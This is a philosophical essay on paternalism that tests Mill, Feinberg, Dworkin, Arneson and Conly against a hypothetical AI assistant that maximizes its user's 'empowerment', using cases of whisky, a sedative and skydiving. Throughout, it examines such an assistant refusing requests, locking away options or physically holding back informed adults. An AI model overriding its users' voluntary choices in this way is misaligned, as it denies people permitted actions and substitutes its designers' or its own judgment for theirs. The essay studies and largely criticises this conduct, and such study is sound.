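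Some of Mill's reasons against interference apply to the assistant better than others. An assistant that reads the drinker's diary and messages knows far more about her circumstances than any member of parliament, and it doesn't find drinking distasteful. But an empowerment objective doesn't take into account what she wants. It rests on the presumption that more capacity is always better for a person, which is the kind of general presumption Mill distrusted. The assistant's designers can also impose their own judgement much as a majority does. Their choice of time horizon determines whether the assistant objects to the drinker or to the skydiver, and every user may get the same setting.

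Mill also worried about people who profit from other people's excesses. He generally thought that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. But he could not decide whether this also protects someone who makes a living from the encouragement, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He called the drink trade's interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil" and thought it justified restrictions on sellers. If the assistant's maker earned a commission on every bottle sold, Mill's view would clearly allow a rule against the assistant suggesting a second bottle.

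### The two verdicts side by side

The table compares Mill's position with that of the strict assistant, which predicts what the person will do and always takes the action with the highest expected empowerment.

| What the assistant might do | Mill | Strict empowerment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the headache, or about the drug's effect on breathing | Allowed, even unasked | Does so if it may change the person's mind |
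| Order the whisky | Allowed | Declines if the chance of her drinking it is above about 4% |
| Lock the cupboard | Not allowed | Does so above the same 4% |
| Call an ambulance when the sedated man stops breathing | Allowed | Does so |
| Hold back a skydiver whose reserve parachute has a fault she doesn't know about, with no time to warn her | Allowed | Does so |
| Hold back a skydiver who knows the risk | Not allowed | Does so if holding her back costs less than 4.3 bit-hours |

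It is harder to tell from Mill's text whether the assistant may decline to order the whisky. Private individuals have no general duty to run errands for a drinker, but Mill's remark about wine suggests that refusing amounts to a ban when she has no other way to get a bottle.

Mill and the assistant agree about the ambulance and the faulty parachute, but for different reasons. Mill would intervene because neither person wants to die, and the assistant because death takes away everything they could do. Once the skydiver knows and accepts the risk, Mill's reason no longer applies, but the assistant's is just as strong.

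The size of the risk matters much less to Mill than to the assistant, which counts a BASE jump as up to 170 times as bad as a skydive. Mill would expect friends to argue harder with the BASE jumper, but they would have no right to hold him back, because a one in 1,300 chance of death is a danger, not a certainty. The jumper's age makes no difference to Mill either, although the assistant would object less to a man of 70 than to one of 30. Mill's rule is hard to accept when the risk is extreme. Taken literally, it would leave someone free to make a jump that kills nine in ten of those who try it, provided he was calm and knew the odds.

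The assistant also compares a warning with a lock only by their results. Suppose the drinker will certainly drink the whisky unless something stops her. Locking the cupboard prevents a loss of 8.2 bit-hours but loses her 0.35, because she has one fewer option. A warning takes no option away, but it would have to change her mind about 96 times in 100 to do as well as the lock. The assistant would therefore leave the decision to her only if she were almost certain to decide against the whisky.

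The original form of the measure, which scores only what a person could do, gives a result closer to Mill's for the cupboard, since locking it can never raise the score. It fits Mill less well for the bridge. The man could turn round at any moment, so holding him back doesn't raise the score, and neither does telling him about the damage if he can already go back. Mill's answer depends on what the man knows and wants, which a count of his possible actions leaves out.

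### Families, drunk drivers and hospital bills

The three cases are self-regarding only because they were set up that way, and many critics doubt that any real conduct is self-regarding. Mill put this objection strongly himself in *On Liberty*, where he has a critic say that "no person is an entirely isolated being". The critic argues that people who ruin their health hurt those who depend on them, become less useful to everyone else, may become a burden, and set a bad example.

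Mill granted most of this, but argued that conduct loses its protection when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody, or brings definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. He thought society could bear vaguer injuries for the sake of freedom. As for the bad example, he argued that if the conduct is harmful, people who see the example also see the harm.

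Suppose the drinker had a small child asleep upstairs. Getting drunk with nobody else in charge would breach her duty to be fit to look after the child. The wrong would be the neglect, just as it would be if she had gone to a concert and left the child alone. Mill said something similar about a man who cannot support his family because he has spent the money on drink. He would be just as much to blame if he had invested it prudently. So the assistant could insist on a babysitter, but after that the whisky would be her own business again. Her mother's distress at her drinking may justify reproaching her for unkindness, but it doesn't entitle anyone to stop her.

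This reply works well for one evening's drinking. It works less well for someone with no job or dependants who drinks every night for ten years, because he breaks no assignable duty and Mill would offer him only advice. Mill answered that society has a person's whole childhood to make him capable of rational conduct, and has itself to blame if many people grow up incapable of it. He added that people of any spirit rebel against coercion and do the opposite. Neither point is much help to a man who is already an alcoholic at 50, though his drinking may not be fully voluntary.

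Drunk driving is a much easier case. If the drinker drove off to buy more whisky, she would put other people at definite risk. Mill allowed even a private person to intervene on seeing someone about to commit a crime, so the assistant could disable the car. He gave no figure for how much risk justifies intervention, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. It also argues that he was concerned with harm to which the victim has not consented, which is why a boxer cannot complain about a broken nose. The skydiver's pilot has likewise consented to the risk, but a passer-by whom the skydiver lands on has not.

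An assistant that maximized only the drinker's own empowerment might also disable the car, but only because she could die in a crash or spend years in prison. It would ignore the danger to the pedestrian. Designers can correct this by adding up everyone's empowerment, as Heitzig and Potham do in their own measure, but a plain sum includes too much. If the drinker were sober on Friday, a neighbour could ask her to help move a piano. When she gets drunk, the neighbour loses that option, and the loss counts against her drinking even though the neighbour had no right to her help.

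Mill had met a version of this argument from the Alliance's secretary, who claimed that the drink trade violated his "social rights" by weakening the society around him. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everybody else behave exactly as they ought, and that it would justify any violation of liberty. If society was going to punish adults for not looking after themselves, he would rather it did so for their own sake than under the pretence of protecting benefits it had no right to demand.

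Hospital costs are a harder case for Mill. Dworkin mentions that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because riders could become "public charges", reasoning he finds very dubious. Mill wrote long before tax-funded health services. Where treatment is free to the patient, other people pay when a skydiver ends up in an emergency department. No single taxpayer can name a duty that the skydiver broke, so Mill's test seems to count the bill as an inconvenience that society can afford to bear. Yet the bill is a predictable sum of money, much less vague than the harm done by a bad example or a missed favour.

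Even so, Mill thought that harm to others doesn't always justify interference, so it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her from jumping. A less restrictive remedy would be for skydivers to carry insurance or pay a levy that covers the cost of treating them. Mill rejected taxes meant to deter, but this levy would only cover costs, and skydivers could keep jumping at their own expense.

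## Feinberg's soft paternalism and the test of voluntariness

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) built a general theory, soft paternalism, from Mill's exceptions for people who don't know of a danger or are in no state to think about it. Its central test is whether a choice is voluntary.

Feinberg argued that a choice someone makes out of ignorance, under a threat or in a drugged frenzy is not really their own, so stopping it is much like protecting them from another person. He held that adults are sovereign over their own lives, so he would let them act on a voluntary choice even if it turns out to be ruinous. He preferred the name "soft anti-paternalism" and kept "soft paternalism" only to avoid confusion.

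The book is about the criminal law, but much of its practical advice to legislators is not to punish people who intervene. For example, a passer-by who holds back an apparently deranged man with a knife should face no charge. The theory therefore covers private individuals who intervene, and it extends to an AI assistant about as easily as Mill's does.

### Foolish but voluntary

Feinberg insisted that a choice can be foolish and still be voluntary. A careful man who wakes with a disabling hangover may have lost count of his drinks or misjudged their effect. If so, he did not choose the hangover. Someone else may find prudence dull, prefer a life of impulse and excitement, and accept the hangovers that come with it. That person's drinking is voluntary because it reflects settled values, even if other people would never choose the same. Feinberg thought it unreasonable to smoke or to leave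 a seat belt unfastened, but he didn't think this made smokers' choices involuntary.

So an assistant that applied Feinberg's test to the drinker would ask whether she has lost count of her drinks, not whether the evening is worth the 8.2 bit-hours of empowerment she loses.

Feinberg identified five kinds of factors that can make a choice less than perfectly voluntary. The table gives his main examples and adds an illustration of how each might arise in the three cases.

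| What a choice may lack | Examples | In the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Infancy, insanity, severe mental disability, coma | The person asking for whisky is a small child |
| Freedom from coercion | Threats, natural emergencies, pressure from a hard bargainer | An employer tells the skydiver to jump for an advertisement or lose her job |
| Freedom from subtler manipulation | Subliminal or post-hypnotic suggestion | An app plants the idea of a drink without the drinker noticing |
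| Knowledge | Mistakes about the facts or the likely consequences | The packet contains a stronger drug than the man thinks |
| A clear head | Impulse, fatigue, strong emotion, alcohol, pain, neurotic compulsion, severe time pressure | The drinker pours her sixth whisky |

Hardly anybody makes a choice that meets every requirement of the test, and some of the requirements are absurd in particular cases. Pain can cloud a decision, but a headache doesn't make taking an aspirin involuntary. If every false belief about the outcome made a choice involuntary, no losing bet would be voluntary. A parachutist who is completely calm may be less alert than she should be.

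In an earlier article, "Legal Paternalism" (1971), Feinberg used Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice as the test, which requires time, information and a clear head. He came to think that so few acts would qualify that soft paternalists would interfere almost as often as hard ones. Aristotle's broader idea of voluntary action was too lax, because it includes what drunkards and small children do as long as they know the circumstances and nobody physically forces them.

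### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Feinberg replaced the fixed line with a standard that moves. A choice has to be voluntary enough for the risk it carries.

The standard of voluntariness rises with how serious and how likely the possible harm is. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, others may tell him but should not take the knife away. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, they must stop him and find out whether he knows. If a very drunk man is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he thinks is a warm pool, others should warn him. If he is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, they should hold him back and question him carefully.

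The standard also rises if the harm would be irreversible, since nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the choice was voluntary. Death is always irreversible, so Feinberg would not let the standard fall very low for any choice that carries a serious risk of death. Even so, he would set a lower standard for an old patient in terrible pain than for a depressed young man. He gave no formula for setting the standard. His example of a low probability of serious injury is 20%, far higher than the risk of a skydive.

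The empowerment assistant uses the expected loss to decide whether to hold someone back. Feinberg would use the severity and probability of the harm only to decide how sure others must be that the choice is the person's own. A BASE jump is far more dangerous than a skydive, so it would justify a much more careful check of the jumper's knowledge and state of mind, but a jumper who passed would be free to jump.

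Feinberg also held that the standard of voluntariness may not be raised because others think the thrill isn't worth the danger. That is their own valuation and has no place in the test. But if the jumper doesn't know about a safer way to get the same thrill, the choice is less voluntary than it looked. Once told, the jumper may still prefer the dangerous way.

### Stopping someone to find out

Suppose a man is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman who sees him may grab his arm at once, because hardly anyone would do such a thing voluntarily. Feinberg treated the involuntariness of the act as a presumption that evidence can overturn. The man doesn't have to prove that he is sane. Others must establish the facts and decide whether the choice is really his, whether or not they think it wise. Even a bad reason would help his case if it made the act easier to understand. If the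 choice is voluntary, they must let him go ahead.

Stopping someone to check whether a choice is voluntary may be justified because people rarely make that choice on purpose, as with eating arsenic on eggs, or because the stakes are high. People kill themselves for such varied reasons that Feinberg saw no general presumption that suicide is voluntary or that it isn't. He would still let others interrupt a suicide attempt long enough to find out, because death is so grave and final.

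An ordinary skydive meets neither condition, because nearly everyone who jumps does so knowingly and the risk is small. The assistant would need a specific sign of trouble, such as a wind warning the jumper hasn't seen, before it could delay her. It could then question her in a few seconds, whereas Feinberg imagined tribunals. But if the assistant kept asking, it might wear her down.

### The first drink and the sixth

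The drinker is sober when she pours her first whisky. She is competent, nobody is pressuring her, she knows she will have a headache on Saturday, and the likely harm is small and temporary, so her choice is easily voluntary enough to pass Feinberg's test.

By the sixth drink, alcohol has impaired her judgement. But the standard of voluntariness for a sixth drink is low too, if the worst likely result is a longer headache. Feinberg saw no reason to stop a drunkard from walking home along a safe road, since even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless they are dangerous. The assistant should therefore let her drink it, though it could mention the time.

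Suppose at midnight she decides to climb out onto the roof, or to take a sedative on top of the whisky. She is no drunker than when she poured the sixth glass, but now she could die, and nobody can tell whether she would take the same risk sober. Feinberg remarked that we are not tempted to let drunks cross unsafe bridges. When a drunk person agrees to a dangerous proposal, he would have others wait until the next day, explain the facts, and stand aside if the person agrees again. The assistant could likewise keep the sedative from her until morning, or hold back a midnight request to book a BASE jump. It could also refuse to pour another whisky once the drink itself would be dangerous.

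### Whether a sober decision covers the drunk ones

In Feinberg's view, choosing to get drunk does not make a person's drunken agreement to something dangerous any more voluntary. Her sober decision to get drunk therefore doesn't mean that she accepted all of this. Criminal courts seldom excuse people who chose to get drunk and then committed a crime, and Feinberg agreed that such people are to blame for the harm they do to others. But if choosing to get drunk also counted as consent, anyone who got a drunk person's permission to injure him could say that the drunk person had brought it on himself.

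Who makes the suggestion also matters. Feinberg imagined a drunk in a bar who presses a wad of $100 bills on an astonished stranger, who keeps it. In another version, the stranger observes the drunk, flatters him and, at the right moment, asks for his $2,000 watch. The man is equally drunk both times. Feinberg was unsure, but he leaned towards treating the gift of money as valid and the gift of the watch as not voluntary enough. By the same reasoning, an assistant may pour a sixth whisky when the drinker asks for one but should not suggest it, especially if its maker earns a commission.

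A sober decision can still determine much of what others should do later, if it is specific. Feinberg described a guest with a drinking problem who asks his host in advance to pour him no more than two drinks, whatever he says later. When the guest demands a third, the host should follow the earlier request. Odysseus's sailors did the same when they left him tied to the mast, as he had ordered, while he begged them to let him go to the Sirens. Feinberg did not discuss sober permission to keep pouring, but his reasoning seems to allow it. If the drinker tells her assistant at seven that she means to finish half the bottle and go to bed, her sixth glass carries out a plan she made sober, but that plan does not cover the roof, which she never considered.

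If she planned to finish half the bottle but says at ten, already drunk, that she has had enough, the assistant should stop pouring. Refusing a drink carries no risk, so her refusal doesn't have to be very voluntary to count. Feinberg similarly reasoned that when someone refuses to join a risky medical experiment because of a false belief, the refusal isn't very voluntary but is voluntary enough to be respected.

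### The patient who wants the drug

Feinberg tested his theory on the case of a patient, Mr Roe, who asks Dr Doe for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If Roe insists it won't and Doe is right, Roe would be harming himself by mistake, so the state may back the doctor. If Roe instead says he wants the harm, his request is odd enough to suggest that something has impaired his mind, but the oddness alone doesn't prove it. Unless someone finds independent evidence of illness, or a third party needs protection, the state has no further ground for stopping him.

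Finally, suppose Roe accepts that the drug will probably harm him and says the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg called this the litmus test for telling a paternalist from a liberal, and he would not let the state stop Roe. He made an exception for a drug that gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death, because anyone who wanted it would probably be irrational. If Roe's drug were harmful in the way cigarettes are, the state might tax it and constantly remind users of the medical facts, but could not ban it.

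The man with the sedative is in much the same position as Roe in the case where Roe wants the drug for pleasure. If the man knows he might stop breathing and has taken that risk seriously, the assistant may warn him and offer to watch over him, but it may not stop him. This doesn't mean the assistant has to fetch the drug, because the argument limits what the state may forbid and does not oblige Dr Doe to write a prescription.

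Now suppose the packet contains a much stronger drug than he thinks. He swallows the powder voluntarily, but he does not voluntarily take a lethal dose. Similarly, someone who sprinkles arsenic on his food from a mislabelled salt cellar does not voluntarily poison himself. Feinberg thought that the description that includes the consequence is the one that matters. An assistant that knows what is in the packet may keep the packet from him.

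The man may hear the warning and refuse to believe it. Richard Arneson, who at the time opposed paternalism more strictly than Feinberg did, held that people who have had a fair chance to learn the facts are entitled to their own mistakes. Feinberg replied that letting a stubborn man die in agony, when he neither wants nor chooses to, is an odd way to respect his autonomy. Feinberg would stop the man if the danger was close to certain. But if the warning rested only on the balance of expert opinion, and the man was a scientist who disagreed with his colleagues, Feinberg would let him act on his own view.

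Many people who buy illegal drugs know they can't be sure what is in them. Feinberg discussed this sort of ignorance in the case of a sportsman who takes an ice-boat onto a lake in April without knowing how thick the ice is. Because the sportsman is aware of his ignorance, he takes the risk voluntarily. Only someone who knows more about the ice may stop him, and then only to tell him. An assistant that has not tested the drug knows no more about its contents than the buyer does, so the buyer's ignorance gives it no ground for interfering.

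### The skydiver and the frightened novice

The licensed skydiver is an easy case because she has trained, she booked the jump in advance, and she knows the risk. In practice, Feinberg would leave her alone even if her love of danger came from a neurosis. Nobody can identify such motives reliably enough to justify interfering, and taking away a way of life she badly needs would be a serious restriction.

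A novice skydiver's terror at the aircraft door doesn't by itself show that she is unwilling, since some people jump because it frightens them, but pressure from others is a reason for concern. Feinberg told the story of Steve Lewis, a stuntman who in 1980 was due to leap over two cars travelling at 100 miles an hour for the American television programme *That's Incredible*. Lewis had made a practice jump that morning, but when the cameras were rolling he said he didn't feel comfortable and asked to postpone. The director screamed at him to jump because it was getting dark and the crew had a plane to catch, and Lewis jumped and lost a foot.

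Nobody threatened Lewis directly, but Feinberg thought that shouting can act like a shove on someone who is tired and frightened. A bystander with a megaphone could rightly have interrupted the filming, but would have had to withdraw if Lewis had then thought it over and agreed to jump. When the risk is this serious, even slight pressure justifies a pause. So if an instructor is shouting at the novice because others are waiting, an assistant in her earpiece could remind her that she can ride back down in the plane.

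The novice's decision to stay on board would need very little voluntariness, because it is safe. But suppose that before takeoff she had told the instructor to push her out, whatever she said at the door. Feinberg's treatment of Odysseus seems to favour the push, since she was calm when she gave the instruction and is now panicking. That is hard to accept, because Odysseus had himself bound to avoid a danger, whereas the novice's instruction would expose her to one.

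### Addiction

Feinberg treated starting on an addictive drug as a practically irreversible choice, so he set a high standard of voluntariness for it. If someone doesn't know that heroin is addictive, or thinks he can live contentedly on the same small dose, his choice to take it doesn't meet that standard. Knowing the facts may not be enough if he has only a dim sense of what they mean, and Feinberg suggested that talking to advanced addicts might help him. If he still wanted a short life of intense pleasure, his choice would be voluntary even by this standard.

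The later doses, which he takes because he craves them, are harder to judge. Feinberg listed addiction among the conditions that tend to make agreements less voluntary. But he also wrote that smoking may well be compulsive and still perfectly voluntary, and he was reluctant to treat a strong habit as an outside force. A lifelong habit of cruelty or greed, however strong, doesn't usually excuse a person from blame.

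Whether a choice is voluntary depends partly on what one takes as given. Feinberg described a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can get out after ten if he joins a dangerous medical experiment. He has little choice compared with a free man, but he may choose freely if one takes his imprisonment as given. Feinberg thought the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Similarly, an addict in withdrawal is under heavy pressure compared with someone who has no craving, but if one takes the craving as given, he chooses his next dose much as someone with a headache chooses an aspirin.

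If craving makes every dose nonvoluntary, others may control much of an addict's life for years, because they could not wait for him to sober up as they could with the drinker. But if craving makes no difference to voluntariness, a man who is already an alcoholic at 50 will get only advice, as he would under Mill's view.

The case of the guest who asked for two drinks suggests a partial solution. Feinberg noted that addicts may be calm and rational just after a dose. An assistant could ask the man then how it should respond to his later demands. If he tells it to order no more than one bottle a week, it can refuse to order a second. This helps only people who want help stopping. A man who calmly says he would rather keep drinking has given the assistant no authority to refuse him.

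### Whether Feinberg stretched the test

If the standard of voluntariness can move, people may move it to get the result they want. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to justify restrictions that are really hard paternalism. The label matters because soft paternalism is morally uncontroversial. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, warns that writers may readily endorse a hard paternalist policy because they mistake it for a soft one. For Pope, paternalism is hard if it restricts substantially voluntary conduct. Suppose someone's choice is substantially voluntary but not voluntary enough for a very high risk. Stopping them would be hard paternalism by Pope's definition and soft by Feinberg's.

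Some of the cases in *Harm to Self* look stretched. A skater sees a red flag and understands that it means danger, but wants to skate there anyway "because it is so pretty". Feinberg would let a bystander hold him back by force on suspicion of derangement, even though the only sign of it is that his reason for skating there seems so poor. He would be free to go if independent tests showed that he was merely foolish and eccentric. Feinberg also allowed legislatures to ban some dangerous agreements if people hardly ever consent to them voluntarily, although the ban would also bind the few who do. An assistant that knows its user has much less justification for a blanket rule.

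In other cases Feinberg refused to stretch the test. He could have justified compulsory motorcycle helmets by calling the choice to ride without one involuntary, but he criticized another philosopher, C. Edwin Harris, for arguing that it was involuntary because such riders lack forethought and discipline. Feinberg proposed safety courses with graphic films of collisions, followed by an exam. He thought the best argument for a helmet law was the distress of other people, above all the driver who kills an unprotected rider, but he wasn't sure this was enough to justify the law and would have rejected it if it wasn't.

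Arneson later came to defend hard paternalism, and he objects to this search for other justifications. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he considers a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. A soft paternalist could defend the law on the grounds that some walkers forget the danger, that treating the wounded costs public money, and that hunters suffer when they shoot someone. Arneson imagines a case where everyone knows the risk, the walkers carry insurance and the hunters feel no regret. The law still seems sensible to him, and he concludes that the harm to the walkers is enough to justify it.

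Arneson also doubts that voluntariness can matter as much as soft paternalists need it to. With luck, a person can have an excellent life without ever choosing very carefully, and bad luck can make a long series of highly voluntary choices all end in disaster. If soft paternalists care about the harm, it is odd that they stop interfering once a choice is voluntary enough. If they care about self-determination, it is odd to stop an impetuous man from racing his car on a foggy road when he is proud of being impetuous.

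Feinberg has a fairly good reply to the charge of stretching. He aimed to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen. The greater the harm, the worse it is to be wrong about whether they chose it, so greater harms justify more careful checks. If the skater passes the tests, he may go back to the ice, whereas a hard paternalist could still keep him off it. But this reply works only if people can pass in practice. An assistant that treated every wish to BASE jump as a symptom, or raised the standard whenever someone met it, would in effect be a hard paternalist.

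The reply does not deal with the walkers in the woods. Pope reports that Feinberg later admitted, in the 1988 final volume of his work on the criminal law, that giving paternalist reasons no weight was too extreme to be plausible. He now thought they were always relevant, but very slight and rarely, if ever, strong enough to override a person's autonomy. This concession gave him less need to describe a foolish choice as involuntary, but it made it harder to explain why the reasons should stay slight however great the harm, for instance when a calm and well-informed man wants to make a jump that kills nine in ten of those who try it.

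## Hard paternalism for the sake of welfare or of freedom

Some hard paternalists would stop a calm, well-informed man from making a jump that kills nine in ten people who try it for the sake of his welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him. Others would stop him for the sake of his freedom, because death would end all his future choices. The reason hardly matters in his case, but it matters a good deal for the drinker, because her evening may make her life better while reducing what she can do. An assistant that maximizes empowerment interferes for the sake of freedom as its formula defines it.

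### Large harms and small interferences

Arneson bases his case for hard paternalism on the point that every right covers trivial matters as well as grave ones. The right to property, for example, protects a spare shirt button as well as a house. A right against paternalism would likewise rule out both a seat-belt law and a religious government that dictated nearly every decision in a person's life. The harm that interference could prevent also varies enormously. Arneson concludes that others should interfere even with a voluntary choice if the person stands to lose a great deal and interference would barely reduce their control over their life. He calls it fanaticism to uphold the right whatever the consequences.

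So Arneson would weigh the size of the harm against the size of the interference. Locking the drinker's cupboard is a fairly small interference, but it prevents little more than a headache. Grounding the skydiver prevents a tiny risk of death and may take away what she enjoys most. The man who wants to make the nine-in-ten jump will probably die if he jumps, but if someone stops him, he can still run the rest of his life as he likes. Arneson's own example of a drug worth banning is methamphetamine, because it offers little pleasure for the long misery it causes. One dose of a sedative that wears off in four hours is not much like methamphetamine, unless the risk to the man's breathing is high.

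Arneson also disagrees with Feinberg about what is good for people. Feinberg thought it depends mainly on what they most basically want, so someone who wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns does well by counting them. Arneson thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want them. He imagines Tom, a young man who decides to kill himself because someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom isn't mentally ill or misinformed, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's theory seems to give Tom a right to go ahead. Arneson replies that a life is a valuable opportunity, and that the person living it is more like a trustee than an owner, with a duty not to throw it away for a frivolous reason. The duty weakens as the opportunity shrinks, so he would not apply it to a patient who is dying in severe pain.

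He adds an argument from fairness. People who choose well gain little from paternalism, while people who choose badly may gain a lot, and they tend to be worse off already through no fault of their own. A law has to treat both groups alike. An assistant could interfere only with those who choose badly, but it would then act on a low opinion of its own user. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* discusses the view that paternalism is wrong because of this insulting distrust.

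### Choosing badly by one's own lights

Unlike Arneson, who is willing to override people's values, Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, mostly accepts those values and argues that people are bad at acting on them. She thinks people have fairly stable aims, such as health and financial security, but underestimate their own risks and give too little weight to future harms. For example, someone may write a sensible shopping list at home and then be tempted by the smell of cupcakes. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked, although they had been given the facts at school and on cigarette packets, and she thought most smokers probably wished they didn't smoke. She would therefore ban cigarettes. Her view is hard paternalism because she doesn't claim that smoking is involuntary; she thinks irrational choices can still be voluntary.

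Dworkin distinguished these two kinds of mistake in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*. One man thinks the inconvenience of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk of injury. Dworkin thought the belt was worth the trouble but still didn't fasten it. He thought the case for compulsion was stronger for someone like himself, because forcing him to wear the belt wouldn't impose anyone else's values on him.

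Conly sets four conditions for a ban:

1. The activity conflicts with people's own long-term aims.
2. The ban works.
3. Its benefits exceed its costs, including the psychological ones.
4. No other measure would do the job more efficiently.

She counts enjoyment among people's long-term aims, and says that a sufficiently rewarding activity, such as skiing, can be worth an immediate risk of death. She also thinks the benefits of alcohol outweigh its dangers, and that Prohibition showed how hard it is to stop people drinking. She thinks American marijuana laws cost a great deal and achieve little, and suspects they owe more to disapproval of users' characters than to concern for their goals. She leaves open the factual question of whether marijuana keeps people from reaching those goals.

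An assistant could investigate that for one person at a time. Conly argues that legislators often judge a purchase better than the buyer does because they aren't in the bakery being tempted. An assistant isn't tempted either, but the drinker planned her evening in advance, while sober. To overrule her on Conly's grounds, the assistant would need evidence that such evenings usually set back her own aims. Conly's proposals also concern legislation, and she thought it would be chaotic for individuals to interfere with each other.

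### Counting the pleasure

A welfare paternalist can approve of things that reduce empowerment, because pleasure counts in their favour. The skydiver with 40 years to live and 16 waking hours a day has about 234,000 waking hours left. At the 2025 American death rate, one jump shortens her waking life by an average of 65 minutes. If all her future hours are about equally good, the jump makes her better off on balance when it is worth more to her than 65 ordinary minutes, as it very likely is for someone who trains and pays to do it.

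By the same reckoning, a BASE jumper loses an expected 46 to 180 hours of life per jump, or roughly three to eleven waking days. A few people might enjoy the jump enough to make up for that. The expected loss from the nine-in-ten jump is 36 years, and it is hard to believe that any jump is worth that. A welfare paternalist can therefore leave the skydiver alone, hesitate over the BASE jumper and stop the third jumper, which Mill's rule does not allow. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how much the jumps are worth.

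The whisky is also good for the drinker's welfare if she enjoys her friends' company more than she minds a slow Saturday, but it scores lower on the empowerment measure.

Similarly, the headache counts in a welfare calculation because it hurts, but in the empowerment calculation only if it makes her clumsier or slower. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, gives horrific but temporary pain as an example of a harm that need not reduce a person's autonomy, narrowly understood. An assistant that cared only about capacity would have no reason to protect anyone from such pain.

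### The contract of slavery

The argument for interfering on behalf of freedom begins with Mill, who opposed nearly all paternalism. In *On Liberty* he approved of English law's refusal to enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery. Mill usually opposed interference out of respect for people's liberty, and because a voluntary choice is some evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, and staying with his master no longer shows that he finds his situation bearable, because he cannot leave. Mill concluded that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom".

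Dworkin thought this argument was partly mistaken. The slave's later conduct is no evidence of what he wants, but his original choice was free, and he may have been right that slavery would serve his interests. Dworkin thought Mill's main concern must have been to preserve the man's ability to make future choices. He drew a general principle from this: "Paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned.

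An empowerment objective is a version of this principle. What matters under it is the range of things a person could bring about, and an assistant may restrict her now if doing so widens that range overall. Unlike Dworkin's principle, it expresses the range as a number and requires the assistant to maximize it. Dworkin called his principle "a very narrow one" and left open how far it could extend.

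Mill's exception was narrower still. The law he approved of lets a man work for a master for as long as he likes, but does not force him to stay. If the drinker had promised her friends to finish the bottle, an assistant that followed Mill's example would refuse to help them hold her to it. She would still be free to drink or to stop, whereas locking the cupboard would take away the option to drink.

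Mill did say that his reasons were "evidently of far wider application". But he added that the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom. Anyone who takes a job or makes a promise accepts such limits. He wanted to leave people a way out, and he doubted that any contracts, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from.

### One night, or a small risk of death

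Taken literally, Dworkin's principle could justify locking away the whisky, since that removes one option and protects all the others. The same reasoning could count against a roller coaster ride, which straps people in for two minutes and leaves them almost nothing to decide. Almost any pleasure that absorbs people or leaves them helpless would need to be justified by some later gain in freedom.

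A comparison with slavery shows how odd this is. Suppose a master leaves a slave one bit of empowerment instead of four during every waking hour for 40 years. The slave loses about 700,000 bit-hours, the equivalent of some 85,000 drunk evenings. The empowerment calculation therefore treats one drunk evening as a very small amount of slavery. But slavery is so objectionable because the slave can't get out of it, even when he changes his mind, whereas the drinker will be sober by Saturday. She also has no master, so nobody else gains the power she loses for the night.

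Dworkin applied the principle less literally and asked what restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own weaknesses. He thought they would want protection from decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, especially those that would leave them unable to make reasoned choices later. His examples were addictive drugs and drugs that destroy mental or physical capacities. He had doubts even about these, since a heroin addict with a cheap and adequate supply might be able to live a fairly normal life. A single evening's drinking is not far-reaching, dangerous or irreversible. One dose of the sedative is dangerous, but it permanently takes away the man's capacity for reasoned choice only if he dies or becomes addicted.

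The risk of death is harder to dismiss, because death ends a person's choices even more completely than slavery does. But a small risk of death is not the same as death, and Dworkin thought people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, "even very great ones". His examples were mountain climbing, bullfighting and racing sports cars. A seat-belt law barely affects the pleasure of driving, whereas a ban on climbing could take away something central to a person's life and sense of who they are.

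The empowerment measure cannot capture this distinction. In the simple model, losing the option to skydive reduces empowerment exactly as much as losing the option to rearrange the bookshelf.

The model does give some protection against a lifelong ban. An extra option adds about 510 bit-hours of empowerment over a year, and each jump removes 4.3 bit-hours at the 2025 death rate. A ban would therefore increase empowerment only for someone who makes more than about 120 jumps a year. But an assistant that decides afresh each morning doesn't need a ban, because it can remove the option just on the days when she means to jump, as with the whisky.

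Grill warns that almost any harm reduces autonomy to some extent, so an exception for the sake of autonomy can end up justifying a great deal of paternalism. Begon raises a related worry that, without a threshold of harm, theories that aim to maximize autonomous choice may permit interference over trivial matters. An empowerment objective has no such threshold, and unlike those theories it applies even when the choice is fully autonomous.

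As a further safeguard, Dworkin required the authorities to prove that the harm is serious and likely, and to use the least restrictive means that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. Conly disputes the second requirement, because people may prefer a plain ban to endless nagging. She has a point about assistants, since one that asked the drinker to reconsider before every glass could ruin the drinker's evening while leaving her formally free.

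### Adults as children

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* likens a good assistant to a good parent, and Feinberg worked out what a parent owes a child in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Children can't yet exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but other people can violate those rights in advance by closing off the options before the child grows up. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust". Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes his example of a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement. The baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off its legs would already be violating that right. In one passage, Feinberg wrote that education should send the child into adult life "with as many open opportunities as possible".

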